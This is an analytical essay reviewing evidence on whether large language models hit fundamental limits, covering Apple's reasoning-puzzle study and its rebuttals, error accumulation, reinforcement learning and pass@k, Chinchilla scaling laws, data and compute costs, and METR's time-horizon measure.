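- In the Tower of Hanoi, the disc puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues also used, the shortest solution takes 31 moves for five discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.
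- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue pieces stand in a row with one gap between the colours, and have to swap sides by sliding and jumping forwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 24 for four pieces of each colour.
- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless her own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

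Apple's team mainly compared models trained to write out long reasoning with similar models that answer more directly. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. Each model got 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

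On easy puzzles, the models without long reasoning did at least as well as the others and used fewer tokens. Long reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on hard ones every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five discs and failed almost every time with eight. In River Crossing with only three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, it usually broke a rule by the fourth move.

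Two other results surprised the team. As the puzzles got harder, the models at first wrote more reasoning, but near the point of collapse they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help either. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Impossible crossings and long answers

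The most damaging reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. It pointed out that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The original experiment included such cases and counted them as failures. Apple's team has since dropped them, but replies that the models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

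*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model had little trouble with up to three pairs and a two-person boat, the setting in which Claude had failed, and it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a four-person boat. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat.

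The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because the 197-crossing solution takes hardly any planning. With a boat for four, two pairs can repeatedly cross and one pair row back. Each pair stays together, so no move breaks the rule. The result still shows that a model can write nearly 200 correct moves in a row, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of its difficulty. The cases with four or five pairs are hard because few sequences of moves work.

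Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long. At about ten tokens per move, the full list for 15 discs takes about 330,000 tokens, five times the models' limit. The objection holds for 13 or more discs, and Apple's team removed those cases too. But the list for eight discs needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit and suggested that the models chose to stop early. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

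Models do sometimes stop early, but that can't explain all the failures. A model that stops early leaves a list that is correct as far as it goes, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the explanation directly by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model working together with a shared memory did worse. They had trouble from four discs on, often moving the same discs back and forth without breaking any rule.

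### A steady error rate looks like a collapse

A low, constant error rate, as in LeCun's formula, would produce a curve similar to the collapse at eight discs, even though the collapse looks like a sudden loss of ability. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success, so a 50% chance becomes 25%, then 6%, then 0.4%.

| Discs | Moves | Solved at 99% per move | Solved at 99.9% | Solved at 99.99% |
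| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 0% | about 0% | 4% |

Cutting the error rate tenfold lets a model solve puzzles with only about three more discs. A plot of success against the number of discs will therefore drop sharply, and even large improvements in models will shift the drop only slightly.

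*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a cleaner test of this explanation. The puzzle always has ten discs, and the model must give the first c moves, so the answer's length varies while the puzzle stays the same. The discs are labelled at random, so the model can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following the curve expected if small random errors accumulate. The paper takes this as evidence that the collapse is not a failure of reasoning.

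Apple's team ran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked its most probable next token, which removes the randomness from how a model writes. The model did slightly worse, collapsing at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that the slips don't come from unlucky random choices of token. But a model can also make small mistakes in working out which token is most probable, and those would accumulate in the same way.

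A constant error rate per move doesn't explain everything. It wouldn't depend on the number of discs, yet Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten discs and made a mistake before move 50 with twelve. It also doesn't explain why Claude did so much worse per move at River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web has few examples of River Crossing with more than a couple of pairs, so the models had little chance to learn it. That would be a gap in training, which is hard to reconcile with their talk of fundamental barriers.

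### Knowing the method and carrying it out

Giving models the algorithm in the prompt would make no difference if they already knew it and failed by making slips, so the finding that it didn't help doesn't prove that they can't follow instructions. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi for 15 discs, and nearly all the programs were correct. This is good evidence that the models knew the method they failed to carry out step by step, but weak evidence that they can reason, because he ran too few trials for firm statistics and the program is in many textbooks.

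The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution method. On every other move, the smallest disc goes to the next peg, always in the same direction, and in between there is only one legal move that leaves the smallest disc alone. The puzzle therefore mostly tests whether a model can keep track of where the discs are. The million-step result of Meyerson and colleagues is consistent with this, since their system gave the model the strategy and the current position for every move.

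Models are less likely to know the solution to Checker Jumping, which should have made it a better test, but the algorithm that Apple's team provided is a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends. Following it means writing out many failed attempts, which may take more work than finding the solution another way, so the experiment doesn't show that models fail when they only have to execute a known solution. *LEAD* (2026) describes a better design, which puts the optimal strategy for both puzzles in the prompt and makes the model write down the position after each move. This shows whether the model chose the wrong move or chose the right move and got the resulting position wrong.

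Shojaee and colleagues gave the models no tools. They compare a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam, where the teacher already knows the answer and wants to test the student's understanding. This is a reasonable way to study what a model can do unaided, but the result doesn't describe LLMs as people use them, and the difference is large. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems about circuits of increasing depth. Without tools, both models' performance collapsed on the deep circuits. When they could write and run code, their success rate per step was much more stable.

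Apple's team also asks how a model that can't reliably follow a sequence of steps could be expected to write complex code. That was a fair question in 2025, but if Amodei is right that LLMs now write most of the code at major AI companies, writing code depends less on reliably following steps than the question implies. Programmers, too, can write a loop that runs a million times, even though they couldn't work through every step in their heads.

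Several of Apple's findings hold up after the replies. The models of early 2025 made mistakes in long sequences of simple steps, well within their token limits, and found some short puzzles harder than some long ones. They also reasoned less on puzzles they were about to fail, and nobody has fully explained why. The collapse on large River Crossing puzzles does not hold up, nor does the inference that a steep curve shows a sudden loss of reasoning.

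### Nine puzzles and six newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) is a larger study and makes a stronger claim. It tested six models on nine kinds of puzzle: three of Apple's four, plus Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, graph colouring, logical formulas, letter-for-digit arithmetic and a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs. Each kind had five or six difficulty levels. The models had no tools and no worked examples, and a program checked each answer.

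On average, the models did well at level 1 and much worse from level 4, with the steepest drop between levels 3 and 4. But they differed greatly from each other:

| Puzzle | What Utsho and colleagues found |
| --- | --- |
| Tower of Hanoi | All six models solved levels 1 and 2. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4. |
| Water jugs | All solved levels 1 to 3. Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4, and none solved level 5. |
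| Logical formulas | Most failed from level 3. GPT-5 Pro succeeded up to level 6. |
| Rubik's Cube | All solved levels 1 to 3. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6. |
| Sudoku | Only Kimi K2 and GPT-5 Pro solved even level 1. |

GPT-5 Pro solved about 80% of all puzzles. The weakest model, Kimi K2, failed to give a complete answer almost half the time. Utsho and colleagues conclude that the failures come from "fundamental limitations" in tracking a changing situation, satisfying many constraints at once and planning. They add that larger models and longer reasoning alone won't produce scalable competence.

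This doesn't follow from their results. They assume that as problems get harder, a system that really reasons would get worse gradually, while a pattern matcher would collapse abruptly. But their own paper's formula for accumulating errors produces an abrupt collapse in the Tower of Hanoi with a constant error rate. A person who understood the puzzle perfectly but made one mistake in a hundred moves would count as a pattern matcher by this test.

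What they call "collapse" also includes running out of tokens. A model collapses, by their definition, if it gives no complete and readable answer within its budget. They set the budget high enough for the easy levels and did not raise it for the hard ones. This may be why GPT-5 Pro collapsed at level 4 of the Tower of Hanoi, when Sinha and colleagues found that a thinking version of GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps of a simpler task. The paper doesn't say how many discs level 4 has, or how many attempts each model got, so this is hard to check. (At least one mistake works in the models' favour. The program that checks Checker Jumping lets a piece jump over its own colour, which the rules forbid.)

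The differences between models are the best evidence against a fundamental limit. If the collapse came from something all LLMs share, it should happen at about the same level for all of them. Instead, one model fails on logical formulas at level 3 while another still succeeds at level 6, and a different model does best on Rubik's Cube. Utsho and colleagues report that each model has its own strengths, which suggests that the thresholds depend on training. The most interesting exception is Sudoku, where all six models did badly. But they had to read and write the grid as a line of 81 characters, and nobody tested people under the same conditions.

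None of these experiments used the leading models of late 2026, so the thresholds they found are already out of date. This is a general weakness of such evidence, because developers have usually released better models by the time a paper has established where some models fail.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If training sets the thresholds, it is unclear how high additional training can raise them. Much of the recent progress in reasoning has come from reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Some researchers argue that this method makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, without enabling it to solve anything new. If they are right, the original training on text may set a ceiling that later training cannot raise.

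They test this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%, of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of 100 problems on a single attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60 of them and never solves the other 40. Its single-attempt score rose from 2% to 60%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solves about 99 problems, while the trained model still solves 60. By these measures, training made the model far more useful but reduced the number of problems it can solve.

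Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning often did better than their base models with one attempt, but no better and sometimes worse with many attempts. They concluded that current methods don't produce fundamentally new ways of reasoning, and that the abilities of the trained models "remain bounded by those of their base models". But they attribute this limit to the methods, suggesting that models may explore too little during training or may need to learn from longer interactions with an environment.

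*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026) is a small study of 29 school-level word problems. When giving its most probable answer, a model with 1.5 billion parameters got these problems wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model already solved them 23.5% of the time when it answered with some randomness, and it solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In short training runs, most of the improvement came from learning to format answers properly. Longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. The study used easy problems and a small model, so we can't infer much from it about what reinforcement learning does on problems that the base model almost never solves.

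Standard training might get stuck on those problems because, as Patel told Sutton, without any successes there is nothing to reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes a curriculum, in which the model works through problems in a planned order. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a hard problem and makes 64 attempts in each round of training. It will succeed about once in 15,600 rounds. If practice on easier problems raises its chance to one in a thousand, it will succeed about once in 16 rounds, and from then on it can learn from the hard problem itself. A method that only strengthens what a model can already do could therefore still take it far beyond its initial ability.

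### What pass@k leaves out

Pass@k usually checks only final answers, which a model can guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a system that picked them at random would have a 23% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 256 attempts. A high score over many attempts may therefore overstate what a base model can work out.

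There is also no sharp boundary between what a base model can and cannot do. An LLM gives every token some probability above zero, so it has some chance of producing any text, including a proof that nobody has found yet. As the number of attempts grows, pass@k approaches 100% on every problem with an answer short enough to write. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem must therefore mean that it could solve it within some number of attempts. That is a reasonable claim if the model succeeds once in four tries. But if it succeeds once in a billion, training that raises its chance to a half has given it a new ability by any practical standard.

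Running a model many times helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can check a formal proof, so a mathematician could run the base model 256 times. There may be no such check for a legal brief or a medical diagnosis. Ability then mostly means reliability, because a model that is right 2% of the time is of no use without a check.

Critics of LLMs tend to overlook some of the evidence in Apple's paper. Shojaee and colleagues compared models with and without long reasoning while giving both the same total number of tokens, so the models that answered directly got more attempts. The two did about equally well on a standard set of mathematics problems, as Yue and colleagues would expect. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME problems from 2024, further ahead on those from 2025, and also ahead on puzzles of medium difficulty, so extra attempts did not make up for the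 lack of long reasoning on these problems. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of having room to write out more steps, but it counts against the idea that such training only reduces the number of attempts a model needs.

Even if Yue and colleagues were right about all reinforcement learning, their result wouldn't establish a fundamental limit, because the base model would set the limit and developers can train better base models. Anyone claiming a fundamental limit would still have to show that base models stop improving too early.

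### An experiment that could find a ceiling

Of the four conditions, the puzzle experiments do best on realistic size, because people do carry out tasks with hundreds of dependent steps. They do worst on the comparison with humans, because neither Apple's team nor Utsho and colleagues tested any people. Someone who had to write out 1,023 moves without a board, and without a single mistake, might well fail too. The experiments also exclude tools that most users would allow, and they test a handful of models once, which can't show what more scale or training would do.

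A better experiment would start with a new kind of puzzle that isn't on the web and a program that generates solvable cases of any size. People and models would get the same notes and tools. The experimenters would train a series of models on small cases of the puzzle, each using ten times the computing power of the last, and measure the error rate per step on larger cases. They would also vary the training method, because a limit that disappears under a different method was caused by the training.

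Suppose the error rate per step fell from 1% to 0.1% and then to 0.01% in successive models. There would be no sign of a ceiling, even though each model would still fail on long enough puzzles and its accuracy would still drop sharply as puzzles got longer. Now suppose the rate fell from 1% to 0.6%, 0.51% and 0.5%, and stayed there whatever training method was tried. A model would then have an even chance of completing about 138 steps without a mistake, and more scale would hardly help. If people with the same tools could solve much longer puzzles, and if checking and voting didn't remove the remaining errors, that would be real evidence of a ceiling for this kind of task. It wouldn't be proof, because an untried training method might still lower the error rate.

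## Scaling laws and the supply of data, compute and money

Developers have long measured the error in predicting text across series of increasingly large models. The best-known curve fitted to the results levels off above zero however large the models become, so it looks like the ceiling that critics of LLMs are searching for. Other critics accept that models could keep improving but expect developers to run out of text, computing power or money.

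### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted this formula to the final loss:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every possible next token. A/N^a is the extra loss from using a network of limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

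The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For that model, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 ≈ 1.81. These losses use natural logarithms, so 1.94 is about 2.8 bits per token, which is the uncertainty, on average, of a choice among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.81 corresponds to about six. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so this improvement requires a hundred times as much computing.

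The published values were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in one of the original plots and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed, and the original paper had rounded its exponents too coarsely.

| Fit | E | Penalty for size | Penalty for data | Chinchilla's loss | Loss with ten times both |
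| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 1.81 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | 1.89 |

The formula changed how developers divided compute between model size and training text. OpenAI researchers had earlier advised using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model with 5.5 times the parameters on only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla used as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms Hoffmann and colleagues' recommendation.

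Developers no longer follow this rule. Meta reportedly trained Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens, over ten times what the rule suggests, according to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024). The rule minimizes loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Researchers have also proposed formulas that fit better, such as the one in *Skaling* (2026). Neither the rule nor these formulas describe reinforcement learning, which doesn't train models to predict text.

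### What the irreducible loss measures

E measures how unpredictable text is. Suppose a story reads "She rolled the die and got a". The ideal predictor gives each of the six numbers a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79, and greater intelligence would not lower it. If the text instead reads "17 × 24 =", the ideal predictor gives 408 a probability close to one, so its loss is close to zero. Tokens that a reader could work out by reasoning therefore add very little to E. If a model's loss fell to E, the model would predict each step of a mathematician's argument as well as anything could from the preceding text.

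So E is not a bound on reasoning, and its estimated value isn't very stable either. The corrected fit raised it by about 0.12 without any change to the models. Under the published formula, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower the loss by roughly the same amount.

The size of a fall in loss is also a poor measure of what a model has gained. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model raises the probability it gives to the right answer from 1/1,000 to 1/2. Its loss on those tokens falls from 6.9 to 0.7, but its average loss falls by only 0.006. The fall of 0.12 in the worked example could come from about twenty new abilities like this one. It could also come from slightly better guesses about names and style that raise the probability of every token by 13%, say from 40% to 45%, in which case the model might gain no noticeable new ability.

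### Predicting abilities from loss or compute

How well loss predicts abilities depends heavily on the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same mixture of text have similar abilities at the same loss, even if their architectures differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) points out that different mixtures can give different abilities for the same compute. Developers often change their mixtures, so a curve fitted to last year's models may not describe this year's.

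The fits are often poor even without that complication. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on the rest. The paper replaces the fitted formula with a neural network that learns from the histories of other models, which reduced the average prediction error on 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.

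In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skipped the loss and predicted accuracy Q directly from training compute C, using the formula −log Q = A/C^α. If each tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, for example, a model that starts at 1% accuracy goes to 10%, 32%, 56%, 75% and then 87%. The gains start small, grow, and then shrink, even though −log Q halves at every step. In a test on 12 benchmarks, with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used for the fit, the average error was about two percentage points.

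This formula has no equivalent of E, so accuracy approaches 100% as compute grows. Krajewski and colleagues assumed this limit, so it isn't evidence against a ceiling. They left the term out on the grounds that a perfect model would get every question right, and they offer another version for benchmarks with faulty answers.

Forecasting is also difficult on hard benchmarks, because small models score about zero and there is no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford addressed this by giving models hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or the whole solution with some words hidden. Accuracy rises smoothly as the hints reveal more, even for models that solve almost nothing unaided, and a bigger hint has much the same effect as a bigger model. The team could therefore fit one formula to hints and scale together and use it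 to predict accuracy without hints. Across three sets of problems, the median forecasting error fell from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

In the team's most striking case, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token. Using only small models, the team predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute to within 3 points of its actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. The small models' unaided scores stayed near zero, and someone who looked only at those might have concluded that there was a ceiling. The hinted formula also allows accuracy to level off below 100%, so in principle it could detect a real ceiling on a benchmark, though errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern.

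These methods forecast scores on existing tests well, but they are much less useful for predicting which new abilities will appear. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) separate the claim that error falls with compute, which experiments could refute, from the claim that new cognitive abilities emerge as error falls. They consider the second claim unfalsifiable because it doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. Carlini's request to name a line in advance therefore applies to believers in scaling too.

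### The disappointment over GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5 is the usual example of scaling that brought too little improvement to justify its cost. Coveney and Succi (2025) note in *The wall confronting large language models* that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as its predecessor, GPT-4o. They describe it as better at writing and expressing empathy but not substantially better at mathematics or science. OpenAI had relied on a larger model and more training in text prediction instead of training the model to reason at length.

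However, the scaling laws predict only a modest improvement. Using ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between model size and training text, lowers the loss by 0.07 on the published fit and 0.05 on the corrected one. GPT-4.5 would be evidence that the law had broken down only if its loss was higher than the formula predicted, and outsiders can't check this because they don't know its loss or even its size. First impressions are also unreliable. Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, many people dismissed it as a waste of money because it was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and scored only moderately better.

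GPT-4.5's results suggest that more training on text prediction had become an inefficient way to improve mathematical ability compared with reinforcement learning. That explains why developers changed methods. But it's weak evidence that LLMs had stopped improving, because the models that did better were also LLMs.

### Can anyone afford to halve the loss?

Coveney and Succi argue from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws rather than from a single model. These laws have no E term, so L = A/N^α. The exponents are small, at 0.075 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.05 for compute. Even if α is 0.1, cutting the loss tenfold takes 10¹⁰ times the resources, and with the exponent for compute it takes 10²⁰ times. A Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a quantity from random samples, needs only a hundred times as many samples to cut its error tenfold, and scientists already consider that slow.

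Despite their title, they describe LLMs as "wall-free, for now", defining a wall as the point where more resources make the results worse. They claim instead that the gains are too expensive to continue.

The calculation goes wrong because no model can remove most of the loss. Chinchilla's loss is 1.94, and E, the lowest loss any predictor could reach, is 1.69. Halving the total to 0.97 is therefore impossible. Chinchilla can halve the 0.25 above E, and on the published fit that takes about a hundred times the compute, which is a large increase but far smaller than a factor of 10²⁰.

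Coveney and Succi answered this objection a year later, with Alex Hansen, in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (Succi, Coveney and Hansen, 2026). They accept that the loss may level off above zero, but reply that this makes the situation worse, because total loss falls more slowly as a model gets closer to the floor. The mathematics is correct, but in the analogy, they are still measuring the walker's altitude instead of her distance from the valley floor. Total loss should fall slowly for a model that has little left to learn about predicting text, as well as for one that learns badly.

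They also offer an explanation for why the exponents are small, and if it is right, the exponents would be hard to increase. Suppose the thing to be learned depends on d independent quantities. To describe it twice as finely in every direction, a learner needs 2^d times as many pieces, which is 8 times as many for three quantities and 1,024 times as many for ten. For a smooth function described in straight-line pieces, the exponent is 4/d. If language depends on around 100 such quantities, as they suppose, the exponent is 0.04, and rougher data would make it smaller still. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) also traces the exponent for data to two measurable properties of the text itself: how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more context, and how fast the correlation between tokens fades with distance.

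If the exponents come from the text, a new architecture might not improve them, so this limit could be harder to remove by redesign than most. But it is a limit on how fast a model learns to predict text. People develop their abilities after a few hundred million words, and they are not thought to do so by following this curve.

Coveney and Succi warn against treating loss as a measure of quality, because slightly wrong predictions of the next word often don't matter and a model occasionally gets better while its loss rises. That is reasonable, but it weakens their argument, since slowly falling loss then needn't mean slowly growing ability. They also say their paper leaves out reasoning models and agents. Their point about accuracy is more persuasive. An LLM that has to produce the numbers in a physics calculation from memory will probably never be as accurate as a simulation, though one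 with access to a computer can run the simulation.

### Running out of text

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated by one of their methods that a model with a trillion parameters should train on 26.5 trillion tokens, about the size of the training set in LeCun's latest calculation. A model with ten trillion parameters should train on 292 trillion. The amount of text people write doesn't grow with the number of chips a company buys, so developers who scale up this way will eventually run out of text. Sutskever thinks they are close to doing so.

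With D fixed, the formula's loss can never fall below E + B/D^b, even for an infinitely large model. If developers had 30 trillion tokens and no more, the shortage would add 0.069 to the loss at any model size under the published fit, but only 0.025 under the corrected fit. Both figures are rough, because they extend the curve to about sixty times as much text as any model in the original experiments was trained on, and because the corrected value of B is very uncertain. But if the corrected fit is about right, adding more text of the same kind to what developers already have would improve a model's predictions very little.

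Developers can also get more out of the text they have. Hoffmann and colleagues cite work in which letting a model look up relevant passages as it writes had about the same effect as training it on ten times as many tokens. Models can write new training data as well, and where a program can check the results, the checker adds information that was not in the original text.

Synthetic data can do harm without a checker. Coveney and Succi warn that models trained on their own output may lose the rare parts of what they learned. Suppose one sentence in a thousand uses an unusual construction, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them uses it, which would leave the successor no examples to learn from. Mixing in human text prevents this, so the shortage of human text still matters most in fields without a checker.

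### The price of reasoning

Reinforcement learning and longer chains of thought have replaced text prediction as the main source of progress, so their cost now matters more than the Chinchilla formula. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, examined that cost in October 2025 and concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over.

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. One shows scores on the AIME rising with the amount of reinforcement learning, and the other shows them rising with the amount of thinking per answer, each over about a hundredfold increase in compute. A hundred times more thinking raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%, but a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement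 learning. Ord found a similar pattern in OpenAI's next model, o3.

Companies could afford tenfold increases in reinforcement learning at first because they had spent so little on it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the original training on text, the first tenfold increase raises total compute by 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of the original training. The next raises the total to 2 times, and the one after that to 11 times, a 450% increase. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more text-prediction compute. Ord estimates that an equally large step through reinforcement learning alone would need a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which nobody could pay for or power.

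Longer thinking is more efficient, but it makes every answer more expensive for users. If a model needs thirty times as many tokens to do well, each answer costs about thirty times as much.

Ord's accounting is the most convincing part of the argument, since it needs almost no assumptions about how models work. The million-fold estimate is much less secure. He read the slopes from charts that had no numbers on their compute axes and mostly covered one mathematics competition, then combined them with separate estimates of how thinking compares with training. His rule also describes the reinforcement learning of 2024 and 2025, and a more efficient method would change it. Developers can also train a model on the results of another model's long thinking, so that it reaches the same answers with less thinking and costs less to use.

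He also distinguishes between making a model more intelligent and giving it more time. This distinction is useful for forecasting costs, but it matters less for the question of a ceiling, because people also solve hard problems by thinking for longer, and no one considers them less intelligent for it.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her main examples, as reported in Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), are that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has over twenty times as many parameters, and that Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. She finds the same trend across two years of entries on a public leaderboard of open models.

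This is good evidence that size alone is a bad predictor. It is weaker evidence about compute, because developers scaled up the training text for many recent small models, far beyond what the Chinchilla rule recommends. Better data and training methods probably explain much of the remaining improvement. But these improvements are evidence against a ceiling. If a model with 8 billion parameters can now do what one with 180 billion could not, a lack of parameters did not cause the older model's failures, and a developer who combines the new methods with a large budget may get further. Hooker's argument is a reason to doubt that buying more chips is the best investment, but other investments could be better even if LLMs have no fundamental limit.

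### When a practical limit is as good as a ceiling

Shortages of text, chips and money are practical limits, and so is the inefficiency of reinforcement learning unless someone shows that no better method exists. No redesign would remove E, but E limits only the error in predicting text. The exponents may also be fixed by the nature of language, in which case improving prediction would take steadily more data and compute. To infer a limit on reasoning from either, one would also have to argue that reasoning can improve only as fast as prediction does, and reinforcement learning has already made that hard to defend.

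A large enough practical limit can have the same effect as a fundamental one for anyone with a deadline. Suppose the next important advance needs a million times as much computing as companies can afford today. If cheaper chips and better algorithms together tripled the effective computing a dollar buys every year, a constant budget would be enough in about 13 years. If they increased it by only 30% a year, it would take more than 50. An investor who needs a return by 2030 can treat both cases as ceilings, but neither supports the claim that LLMs will never reach human level.

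It also depends on what the ability is worth. Suppose an LLM could match a good researcher, but only with $10,000 of computing per question. Firms wouldn't use it to answer customers' emails, so by Patel's economic test it would fall well short of AGI. But a drug company with a question worth millions would think $10,000 cheap. LLMs would then have reached human-level reasoning, and cost would limit only how often anyone used it.

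## Trends in measured capability

Another way to look for a ceiling is to test each new model and see whether the gains are shrinking. The results reflect every kind of improvement, including reinforcement learning and better tools, which the Chinchilla formula leaves out. They also bear on Ruthenis's claim about long tasks, because the best-known trend in AI is in the length of the tasks that models can complete.

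### How METR measures a time horizon

That trend comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a paper from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. Models usually finish several times faster than a person would.

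METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals in these fields to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for one hour and four hours is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite they analysed had no usable measurements, so METR relied on an expert's figure instead. Each model attempts every task six times, with tools, and a program scores the results. METR then fits this curve:

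log(p / (1 − p)) = β · (log h − log t)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and p/(1 − p) is the odds of success. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β measures how fast the odds of success fall as tasks get longer.

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The odds of success therefore drop from 4:1 to 1:1 as tasks become almost eleven times as long, or by about a third with each doubling. If that pattern held, the model would still have a 40% chance of success on tasks of nearly ten hours.

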